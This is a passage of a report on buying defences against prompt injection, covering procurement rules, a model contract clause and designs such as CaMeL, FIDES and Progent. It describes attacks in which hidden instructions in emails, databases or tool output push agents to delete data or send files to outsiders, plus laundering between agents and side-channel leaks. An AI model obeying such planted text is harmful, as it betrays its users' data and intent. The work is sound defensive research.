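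In 2020, a group called Debate Security published the best-known survey of security buyers, based on interviews with more than 100 people, including heads of security at large companies, vendors, testing organisations and government agencies. 90% thought security technology was less effective than it should be, and 92% described a breakdown in the relationship between buyers and vendors. Few buyers outside government used detailed independent assessments, and even the largest companies lacked the staff to assess everything they bought. The findings are based on interviewees' opinions, and Debate Security did not test any products. The interviews are good evidence that buyers struggle to judge quality, but they don't show that better products have left the market.

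### Certificates that attract the wrong sellers

In the same interviews, 70% of participants thought that independent and transparent assessment would help. Whether it helps depends on how hard it is to pass and who pays for it.

In the 2000s, websites paid a company called TRUSTe for a privacy seal to show visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using separate data on which sites sent spam or distributed harmful software. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe did little checking, so dishonest sites could get the seal easily, and they had the most to gain from looking honest. A rival scheme, BBBOnline, checked more carefully, and its members were slightly more trustworthy than average.

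Anderson had found a related fault in the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate security products. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so vendors look for the one that will ask the fewest questions, and strict laboratories lose business.

A certificate may also not cover the risk that worries the buyer. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI, means that a company has a system for managing its AI, with assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. A vendor can legitimately hold that certificate and still sell a detector that an attacker can bypass within hours.

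### A purchase, step by step

Imagine a city council that wants an assistant to read residents' emails, look up their records and draft replies.

The council first writes down what it needs. If it asks for a product that stops all prompt injection, no honest vendor can bid, and the council creates a market for lemons. David C of the NCSC advised buyers to beware products said to "stop" prompt injection and to look instead for vendors who understand how their products reduce the risk. A better specification names the harm and the failure rate the council will tolerate. For example, the council might require ordinary code to block any reply to an address that isn't on the resident's file, and need the guardrail only to reduce the number of misleading drafts that reach staff.

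When vendors send their evidence, the council should ask whether the attackers could adapt, how many attempts they had, which product version and model they attacked, and who paid them. It should also ask how the product handles attacks with new wording, since David C was wary of anything that works by blocking known bad phrases. Comparisons from other customers may be scarce because some software licences forbid publishing test results without the vendor's consent. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose database tests embarrassed Oracle in the 1980s.

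The next test uses the council's own kind of work, with invented residents and records. If a product failed in 1% of scenarios, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent scenarios would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). The council therefore needs about 300 scenarios without a failure before it can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and even then only for attacks like those the testers tried. By the same reasoning, 3,000 harmless emails with no false alarm would support a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The false-alarm test is far cheaper, because the council already has plenty of harmless emails but needs skilled people to write good attacks.

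The contract should record the test results and the version tested. Otherwise the vendor's standard terms will apply, and these commonly disclaim any promise that the product will work for the customer's purpose.

Somebody has to monitor the system after it is installed. David C recommended logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. An attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls can be an early warning. The council also has to notice when the product changes. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a government to buy a model. Paying per use through the provider's interface is quick and needs almost no hardware. A private copy costs more unless the government uses it heavily, but its version does not change unexpectedly. Security test results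 therefore stay valid, but the council misses any improvement in the model's resistance to attack.

When the contract comes up for renewal, the council should order new tests, because last year's results are weak evidence of how the product will handle this year's attacks. It should also check its logs to see how many alarms were real. The council should agree on exit terms before it first signs, because leaving will be expensive once staff have built their routines around the product.

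### What current rules require

US federal agencies buy under rules from two main bodies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets policy for the whole executive branch, and the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use.

OMB's memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025 set minimum requirements for buying AI. A second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers language models but focuses on whether their answers are truthful and politically neutral. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that the first requires independent evaluation but the second lets vendors evaluate themselves. Vendors must supply documents such as a model card, which summarizes a model's training, risks and test scores, but OMB set no minimum level of detail. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent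 practicable". Hickok also interviewed more than 20 public purchasing officials, who all wanted meaningful transparency and robust evaluation before purchase. She runs an advocacy group that had proposed stricter rules, and her subject is bias. The same gap exists for security, since a vendor could meet the documentation requirement with a score from a static test.

GSA's new, tougher contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a change to purchasing rules that an agency can make before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. The contractor must report within seven calendar days any material change that weakens the model's guardrails. The law firm Wiley's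 *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause covers agents, overrides conflicting terms of service and gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation.

None of the duties that Will and Wiley describe mentions prompt injection. The government's right to assess "other factors" is broad enough to include it, but doesn't require anyone to test for it. The seven-day notice covers only changes that make a product weaker, so a contractor who learns of a new attack on an unchanged product may not have to report it.

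The digital-rights group EFF objected that an early draft of GSA's clause barred AI systems from refusing a request because of the contractor's own policies, which would have forced companies to disable guardrails. GSA rewrote the clause twice after comments.

Technical standards may eventually be more specific. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must draw on. An overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists two planned overlays for agents, one for single agents and one for several working together. (An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) So far NIST has posted only an annotated outline. It covers predictive AI, meaning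 systems that forecast or classify, so it is little help with an email assistant. An overlay for agents would matter more than most guidance because agencies already have to show that they follow the catalogue.

On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), which classifies attacks on AI systems and the mitigations for them. The draft focuses on agents, and NIST will take comments until 18 December. Shared definitions would let a buyer specify a security test without having to define its own terms, but a taxonomy does not establish what result counts as a pass.

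In October 2026, NIST, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions. Several would limit the damage from a prompt injection, such as giving an agent only the access its task needs and letting it reach only approved network addresses. But the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which nobody told the agent to do what it did. In a footnote, they explain that an agent following an injected prompt has received an instruction, so they don't treat injection as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction makes sense for studying agents that misbehave on their own. A hijacked agent can still cause an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but a buyer shouldn't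 assume that a vendor following the ten practices has a plan for prompt injection.

In Europe the main reference is TS 104 223, a baseline for AI security from the standards body ETSI, based on a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal, and it lists indirect prompt injection among the risks particular to AI. It recommends independent security testers and calls for developers to retest after a major update, as they would test a new version. David C aligned his advice with it. A buyer can require compliance with the standard in a contract, but the standard sets no maximum attack success rate for products.

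The most cautious official advice concerns whether to buy an agent at all. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote with agencies from Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. Under that advice, the council's assistant would not have access to residents' records, however good its guardrail.

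These documents differ in legal force, and the most binding ones are the least specific. The GSA clause binds contractors but leaves the choice of tests to the government. ETSI describes a sensible testing process, but nobody has to follow it unless a contract or another rule requires it. None of the requirements above obliges a vendor to show how its product performs against adaptive prompt injection.

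### One guardrail service for a whole government

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, runs a shared service called Sentinel so that other agencies don't each have to buy their own guardrails. Sentinel screens the inputs and outputs of their AI applications for prompt injection, data leaks and toxic language. According to GovTech Singapore's *Features & Roadmap*, it combines guardrails from outside vendors with some that GovTech built, and agencies share one cloud system. One of GovTech's own guardrails, LionGuard, detects harmful text in the mix of languages Singaporeans use, which products trained mostly on American English handle badly.

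Sharing one security team across agencies makes sense in the lemons model, where buyers struggle to judge quality. A skilled team can test products that 50 agencies could not each test properly, so vendors gain less from flattering demonstrations. The team can also replace a failing guardrail without 50 new contracts. Because it can see attacks on all the agencies, it can use what it learns from an attack on one to help protect the others.

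The drawback of a shared guardrail is that an attacker who finds wording that gets past it in one agency's public chatbot can try the same wording on every other agency that uses it. Agencies also handle different kinds of harmless text. A threshold that suits a tourism chatbot could cause too many false alarms in a police unit, because the unit's ordinary mail is full of threats and fraud. GovTech offers customised guardrails, which helps, but each customised version needs its own test.

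GovTech's feature list describes vulnerabilities as "actively mitigated" but gives no attack success rate, false-alarm rate or cost. Sentinel therefore shows that a government can organise guardrails centrally, but not that doing so improves protection. The US government has centralised less. Its shared platform, USAi, gives agencies access to several companies' models but, according to a USAi statement quoted by Hickok, has no guardrails "beyond those provided by our model providers".

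### Who sells guardrails

Many buyers get a guardrail from the company that already supplies their model or cloud service. Microsoft offers Prompt Shields, Google offers Model Armor and Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails. Meta gives PromptGuard away. The independent market began with start-ups, and large security companies bought many of the best-known ones within about a year.

| Buyer | Start-up | Announced |
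|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 |

F5 said the price of CalypsoAI was $180 million. Most of these purchases came before *The Attacker Moves Second* appeared in October 2025, so those buyers did not have the paper's evidence about detectors, including Protect AI's.

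Akerlof thought that brand names could protect buyers in a market for lemons, because a company with a reputation loses future sales when it sells a bad product. By that reasoning, guardrails from Cisco or Palo Alto Networks should be a safer purchase than those from an unknown start-up. But this protection depends on customers noticing the failure and tracing it to the product, which they often can't do with prompt injection, as the unresolved questions about the Cline intrusion show. A large vendor can also sell the guardrail in a package with firewalls and monitoring software, and few customers would give up the whole package over one weak component.

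Packages also make spending hard to measure, and there is no reliable public figure for guardrails alone. The research company Gartner forecast in 2025 that the world would spend $213 billion on information security that year, but that figure includes everything from firewalls to consultants. Market-research firms sell estimates for "AI security", a label that can cover both tools that protect AI and tools that use AI to protect something else.

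### A model clause

A contract can cover some of what the rules leave out. The draft clause below is for a buyer whose agent reads text from strangers and can also take actions. The Schedule is an attachment in which the two sides agree on the limits and sums.

1. Before acceptance, a tester independent of the Supplier shall attack the Product in the configuration that the Buyer will use. The Buyer shall choose and pay the tester. The tester shall know how the Product's defences work and shall revise its attacks in response to them. It shall report the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts per scenario, and the time and computing power it spent.
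2. The Supplier shall disclose the share of harmless inputs that the Product blocks or flags. The tester shall check this figure on at least 3,000 harmless inputs from the Buyer, at the same settings as in the attack test.
3. The Supplier shall give 14 days' notice before it changes the Product, its settings or a model on which it relies. If someone else makes the change, the Supplier shall give notice within three working days of learning of it. The Buyer may then order a new test, which shall include new attacks.
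4. If a test shows a rate above the limits in the Schedule, the Supplier shall have 30 days to correct it, and the Buyer may suspend use and payment until it does. If the Product still exceeds the limits, the Buyer may end the contract, recover fees paid in advance and recover the cost of replacing the Product, up to a sum in the Schedule.
5. A successful attack is not in itself a breach of this clause. The Buyer may share test results with other public bodies but shall withhold details that would help an attacker.

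The buyer pays the tester to address Anderson's objection to the Common Criteria. The tester reports three rates because attackers' success can rise steeply with repeated attempts, as it did against Claude Opus 4.5. Paragraph 2 requires the same settings for both tests because a supplier could otherwise use a strict threshold for attacks and a lax one for ordinary mail. A supplier that knowingly gave the US government a false figure might also be liable under the False Claims Act.

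The remedy depends on test results because the cause of a real incident is hard to prove. This also means an honest supplier can sign the clause, since the supplier promises a measured rate rather than protection against every attack.

Paragraph 4 limits replacement costs to an agreed sum rather than a percentage of the price. Will reports that GSA capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the order. AI companies have sold to the US government at token prices. Hickok mentions a $1 contract with OpenAI and an offer from xAI at $0.42 per agency. On a $1 order, a 25% cap would limit the contractor's liability to 25 cents, which would not cover the cost of removing a system.

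Suppliers will worry about revealing their secrets. In June, Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that GSA's revised draft did not require contractors to disclose source code, trade secrets or model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). The model clause can work with the same protection, because the tester needs only a description of the defences and access to the running product, and can sign a confidentiality agreement.

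The limits are the hardest part to fill in. Suppose the council expects 200 hostile emails a year and accepts a success rate of 2% per email. It should then expect about four successful attacks a year and has to consider what each could do. If the worst result is a silly draft that an employee deletes, four is tolerable. If an attack could send out a resident's medical file, the council should remove the tool that makes this possible rather than set a lower limit.

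### What the clause costs and what it does to small vendors

Hiring skilled attackers to test a product is expensive, and the price depends little on the size of the contract. Suppose a test costs $30,000. It adds 5% to a $600,000 contract but triples the first year's bill on a $15,000 contract, and every retest adds to that. In Akerlof's example, selling a good product creates a gain of 30, so a test that costs more than 30 per sale is not worth running, even if it works perfectly.

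Buyers can share the cost of testing. If 40 councils use the same product, one $30,000 test of its standard configuration costs each of them $750, and each can add a small test of its own tools and mail. Paragraph 5 lets public bodies share the results. A central team like Singapore's could run the tests. Buyers could also reserve the full clause for agents that can do serious harm, and require only disclosure and notice of changes for chatbots with no tools and no confidential data.

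Small vendors don't pay the tester under this clause, but they still have to support the test, fix what it finds and go a month without payment, all of which is easier for large companies. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, made similar complaints about GSA's clause in August and asked for a phased introduction and lighter compliance burdens. It also said the duties that would pass down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. Those developers publish a model's weights for anyone to use and may have no relationship with the contractor who uses them. The model clause therefore makes the supplier responsible for giving notice, since the supplier at least knows which model it chose. Paying into a neutral account during the 30 days would ease the strain on small companies while keeping the buyer's leverage.

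A good small vendor may also gain the most from the clause. It has no brand to reassure buyers, and its honest claim of a 5% failure rate looks worse than a competitor's claim of zero failures on a static test. An independent test would give it evidence that buyers can believe.

That benefit depends on a test that separates good products from bad. Nasr and colleagues' strongest attacks beat nearly every defence, and a test that every product fails can't help a buyer choose between them. Geng and colleagues' weaker attacker did separate the defences, though some of the strongest ones greatly reduced usefulness. This is why the clause calls for results at several levels of attacker effort, together with false alarms. If products still look alike at the level of effort the buyer expects from real attackers, the buyer has learned that no better guardrail is on sale and can spend the money on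 restricting what the agent can do.

Testers also sell a service, and buyers may find its quality just as hard to judge. A careless tester finds few successful attacks, so a weak product can look strong. A buyer can check testers by giving each one a product with a known weakness and seeing whether they find it. A single council could hardly afford this, but a national agency could do it for all councils and publish a list of the testers who passed.

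## How system design can keep hostile text from choosing actions

A buyer who can't find a strong enough guardrail can still limit what a hijacked agent can do. Some researchers want to change the model so that it represents instructions and data differently and stops confusing them. Others accept that the model will sometimes be fooled and design separation architectures, which change the system around the model so that hostile text cannot choose the agent's actions. Prototypes of these architectures already work and offer guarantees that no detector can, but the guarantees are narrower than they first appear.

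### Changing the model

Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A word normally gets the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email. Segment embeddings add a second list of numbers to each token's embedding, using one list for instructions and a different one for data. ASIDE, the method Red Hat considers promising, instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens. In both cases the application labels the text as instructions or data, so an attacker can't change the label by imitating the developer's style.

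The model still has to learn what these marks mean, and training can only make it likely to respect them. A company can't add either method to a model it rents through a provider's interface, because both change the model's inner workings.

Results for related methods are discouraging. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Zverev and colleagues that neither prompting nor further training reliably gives current models a usable separation of instructions and data. They also cite an attack by Pandya and colleagues, tailored to the models' architecture, that succeeded against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor up to 85% to 95% of the time. Those defences rely on training rather than altered embeddings, so the attack doesn't show that ASIDE would fail. But ASIDE would have to withstand similar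 attacks before anyone could rely on it, so for now it should be treated as research.

Work on the system around the model is further along. Several groups have published working prototypes, and developers can add one of them, Progent, to an existing agent without rebuilding it. Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark researchers also used to test guardrails. It simulates an office suite, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service, with 97 tasks for the agent and about 35 goals for the attacker. The attacker's instructions sit in data that the agent's tools return, such as an email or the description of a bank transaction. Testers measure the share of tasks the agent completes and the share of attacks that succeed. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so AgentDojo is a static test unless researchers write new ones.

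### One request through CaMeL

The best-known separation architecture is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, without seeing what they contain.

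Suppose a user types "send the file Bob asked for to the address in his email". CaMeL gives its planning model that sentence and a description of the available tools, but nothing from the mailbox. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. Simplified, it might look like this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Bob")
name    = ask_reader("Which file does Bob want?", email)
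address = ask_reader("Which address does he give?", email)
file    = get_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

Now suppose that Bob's email quotes a message from a stranger, which contains a hidden order to delete the mailbox and send the salary file to an outside address. The attack meets four obstacles:

1. The planning model wrote the program before anything opened the email. The program has no line that deletes anything, and the hidden order can't add one.
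2. The second model, here called the reader, sees the hidden order and may obey it. But it has no tools, so all it can do is return a false file name and a false address. CaMeL can also require an answer to have a certain form, such as that of an email address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, attaches tags to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it. The address gets a tag showing that it came from an email, and the salary file gets one listing the people with access to it.
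4. Before the last line runs, the interpreter calls a policy, a short piece of code that allows or refuses the action. A sensible policy would send the file only to a trusted address or to someone who may already read it. The stranger is neither, so the policy refuses, or asks the user to decide.

Willison's original design lacks the last check, so the salary file would have gone to the stranger. Google DeepMind's researchers pointed out this flaw, and Willison (2025) agreed in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. He called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed to provide strong guarantees.

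An attacker could still do some harm. If the hidden text changed only the file name, to that of another file Bob is allowed to read, every check would pass and Bob would receive the wrong document. The policy also can't distinguish a stranger's address from a new one that belongs to Bob, so the user would have to approve any new address.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL running on OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026), which repeated the test with its own setup, found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that add wording to the prompt or filter text.

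Other tests found a much larger loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL and their own extension of it on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49. On another 22, both systems ran a plan that didn't do what the user had asked, and on 17 both blocked a harmless plan because it broke a policy.

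A better planning model should produce fewer bad plans, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on industrial-maintenance tasks shared among several agents. With no policies switched on, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, even a better model can't complete a harmless task if the policies forbid every way of doing it. A completion rate for CaMeL therefore means little unless the seller also states which model and policies were used.

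### Labels on data: FIDES

CaMeL's planning model has to set out every step in advance. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers built, lets the agent pick one step at a time, as usual, and labels every piece of data the agent handles. Each label records the data's integrity (trusted or untrusted) and its confidentiality (the set of people who may read it) (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

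When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label in both respects. It is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read it:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (max(i₁, i₂), R₁ ∩ R₂), where U ranks above T.

If one file is open to Ann, Bob and Carol and another is open to Bob, Carol and Dan, a summary of both can go only to Bob and Carol.

Ordinary code then checks two rules before each tool call. Under the integrity rule, an agent may take a consequential action only if both the decision to act and the details of the action depend on trusted data alone. Under the confidentiality rule, the agent may send data only to that data's permitted readers. An operator can require both rules or just one. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the same labels to agents that type commands into a computer, describes a looser policy that allows an action if it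 satisfies either rule. This policy lets a user deliberately send a file to an outsider but prevents hostile text from making the agent do so.

In a simple agent, these rules would block too much. Once the agent read Bob's email, everything it did afterwards would count as influenced by untrusted text, so it could no longer send anything. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the agent only the variable's name. If the agent needs to know something about the contents, an isolated model can answer in a restricted form. For example, if the user says "add any meeting Bob proposes to my calendar", the agent can ask whether the email contains a meeting request and allow only "yes" or "no". A hostile email can change that answer, but one bit of information is too little to deliver a new instruction. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and time,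 and the agent passes them to the calendar without seeing them.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never against FIDES with its rules on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
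|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES with rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

Hiding text in variables recovers some of the usefulness that the rules remove, but far from all of it. A stronger model helped here too, with FIDES completing 68% of the travel tasks using OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% using a weaker model.

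The finding of zero successful attacks depends heavily on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels could not miss any attack in the test. A company labelling its own data has no list of the fields that attackers will use. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also counted three attacks as successful against FIDES with its rules on, but the researchers discounted them after inspection. They discounted attacks in the study for reasons such as the policy allowing the action, as with a Slack message that contained no link, or the attack altering only some text. Those reasons are fair for judging whether FIDES enforced its rules, but a customer might still count a false message as a successful attack.

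### Rules for each tool call: Progent

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system from a team led by researchers at Berkeley, is easier to install because it sits between an existing agent and its tools. It uses a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on how the agent may use it. One rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the list and blocks any call that no rule allows.

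Few companies could write separate rules for every request, so a language model writes the first set from the user's words. The rules then have to change as the agent learns more. If the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, the first rules allow it only to find that email. The to-do list may require reading other messages and posting a summary, which the agent can't do without new rules. By then, the model that proposes those rules has read text that an attacker could have written.

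Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that tests logical conditions exactly, to compare each proposed list of the agent's permissions with the current one. If the new list allows nothing that the old one forbade, Progent adopts it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from the user or from a setting chosen in advance. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions.

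With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without making the agent less useful. The researchers excluded two attack goals that steer the agent towards a different hotel, which they considered outside Progent's scope. To simulate a careless user, they automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. The result is impressive in that real users would probably refuse some of the bad requests, but automatic approval removes the protection Progent guarantees, which is that permissions can't grow without approval. The 1.0% is therefore mostly evidence that GPT-4o wrote good rules when it faced a fixed set of attacks. When people reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

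On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

### An adaptive test of Progent

The detectors also looked strong in static tests, until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. In their own tests of Progent, Shi and colleagues found that three adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate only slightly. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe published an outside test.

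The attack targeted Progent's weakest part, the language model that writes its rules. The injection told the agent to perform the malicious action and described it as a harmless step that someone had already authorised, so that the rule-writing model might permit it. One small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both the agent and the rule writer. The test covered eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, and everything was run three times.

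| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack unexpectedly did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite wording meant for the rule writer also made the order less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. If so, the low figure reflects a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Unlike Nasr and colleagues' attacks, this one was a single handwritten template that nobody revised after it failed. The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because this small model ignored every injection there even without a defence.

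The researchers also didn't try the most obvious way around a list of rules, which is to achieve the attacker's goal using only calls the rules allow. Their result fits the theory that deterministic checks are harder to beat than detectors, but it adds little evidence. There are already good reasons to believe the theory, because persuasive wording has no effect on ordinary code. LaunchSafe also builds its own products on deterministic checks.

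The drawbacks were clearer. Progent lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Shi and colleagues had found almost no loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, so a weak rule writer may reduce the number of tasks completed as well as create security risks.

### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

An agent with a narrow job may not need a custom interpreter or a system of labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The researchers, from universities and companies including Google, IBM and Invariant Labs, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current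 models.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives only in those results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about its own document |
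| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans, and a model without tools reads | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | The query that the model makes before the removal |

The last pattern deals with hostile users. If a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount, the model first turns the message into a database search. The system then deletes the message, so the model writes its reply from the search results alone.

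Map-reduce might have protected Cline if its agent only had to sort issue reports. A model without tools would read each report and return one label from a fixed list, and ordinary code would apply the label. A hostile title could still get its own report mislabelled, but it couldn't trigger a command. Developers can build something like this today if they accept an agent that does only one job.

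### Several agents and whole plans

Companies increasingly use a coordinating agent that hands work to specialised ones, and CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants. In the applicant database, they had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator both handled the instruction as data. The coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the outsider.

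The researchers call this boundary laundering. They proved that, under mild assumptions about what agents can ask one another to do, any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source is vulnerable to it, even if each agent is secure alone. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which may not depend on the output of any tool, and another for data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see.

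Across five models, with 949 attacks on each, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. The planted database instruction is therefore stronger evidence than these averages that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. Agents that remember earlier requests raise a related problem, which *SPA* (2026) addresses by extending information-flow labels across requests.

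Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL in another direction. CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so it has no natural way to enforce a rule about the whole job, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of every sequence of steps it could produce and checks the map against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. For example,

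AG(isolate ⇒ approved)

means that at every point on every possible path, the agent isolates a computer from the network only if someone has already approved it. If a plan could break a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model how, and the model tries again. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo.

CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. Most of the others depend on facts that are known only while the plan runs, such as who can read a file at that moment, so CaMeL's own checks are still needed. In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so this result shows that CaMeLoT can enforce more kinds of rule, but not that it stops more prompt injections.

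### Is such an agent "not vulnerable"?

A vendor that adopts one of these designs may want to advertise its agent as "not vulnerable" to prompt injection. For CaMeL, it would be more accurate to say that hostile text can't add a tool call to the agent's plan, as long as the software correctly separates trusted from untrusted text. This protection is valuable, but an attacker still has several options.

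The simplest attack is to corrupt the data inside a permitted action. If a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to the boss, a hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it can rewrite the message. If the plan treats urgent emails differently from others, hostile data can also affect which branch of the program runs. And if the agent only shows the user a summary, there may be no action to check, but a false summary could still persuade the user to do something harmful.

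Information can also escape through side channels, indirect signals that the tracking system doesn't record. Garby and colleagues describe one in CaMeL. For example, a program might start with two switches on. If the user's bank balance is high, it turns off the first switch. If the first switch is still on, it turns off the second. If the second is still on, it sends an email. The email therefore reveals that the balance is high, which is secret. But when the balance is high, the program never touches the second switch, so CaMeL still treats that switch as public. An attacker can't insert this code, because the planning model doesn't read hostile text, but an ordinary plan might contain the same pattern.

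CaMeL's retries after a failure create a second leak. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a six-digit code, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. FIDES also has gaps, because it deliberately doesn't track what an observer could infer from the order or timing of tool calls.

Better engineering can close some of these leaks. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language and used a computer to check the proof that its labels track information correctly. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent was about as useful as CaMeL without its policy checks, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

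However, a proof cannot correct a wrong label. All these systems trust what the user types, and users paste in text from elsewhere. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found would cause the same problem. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

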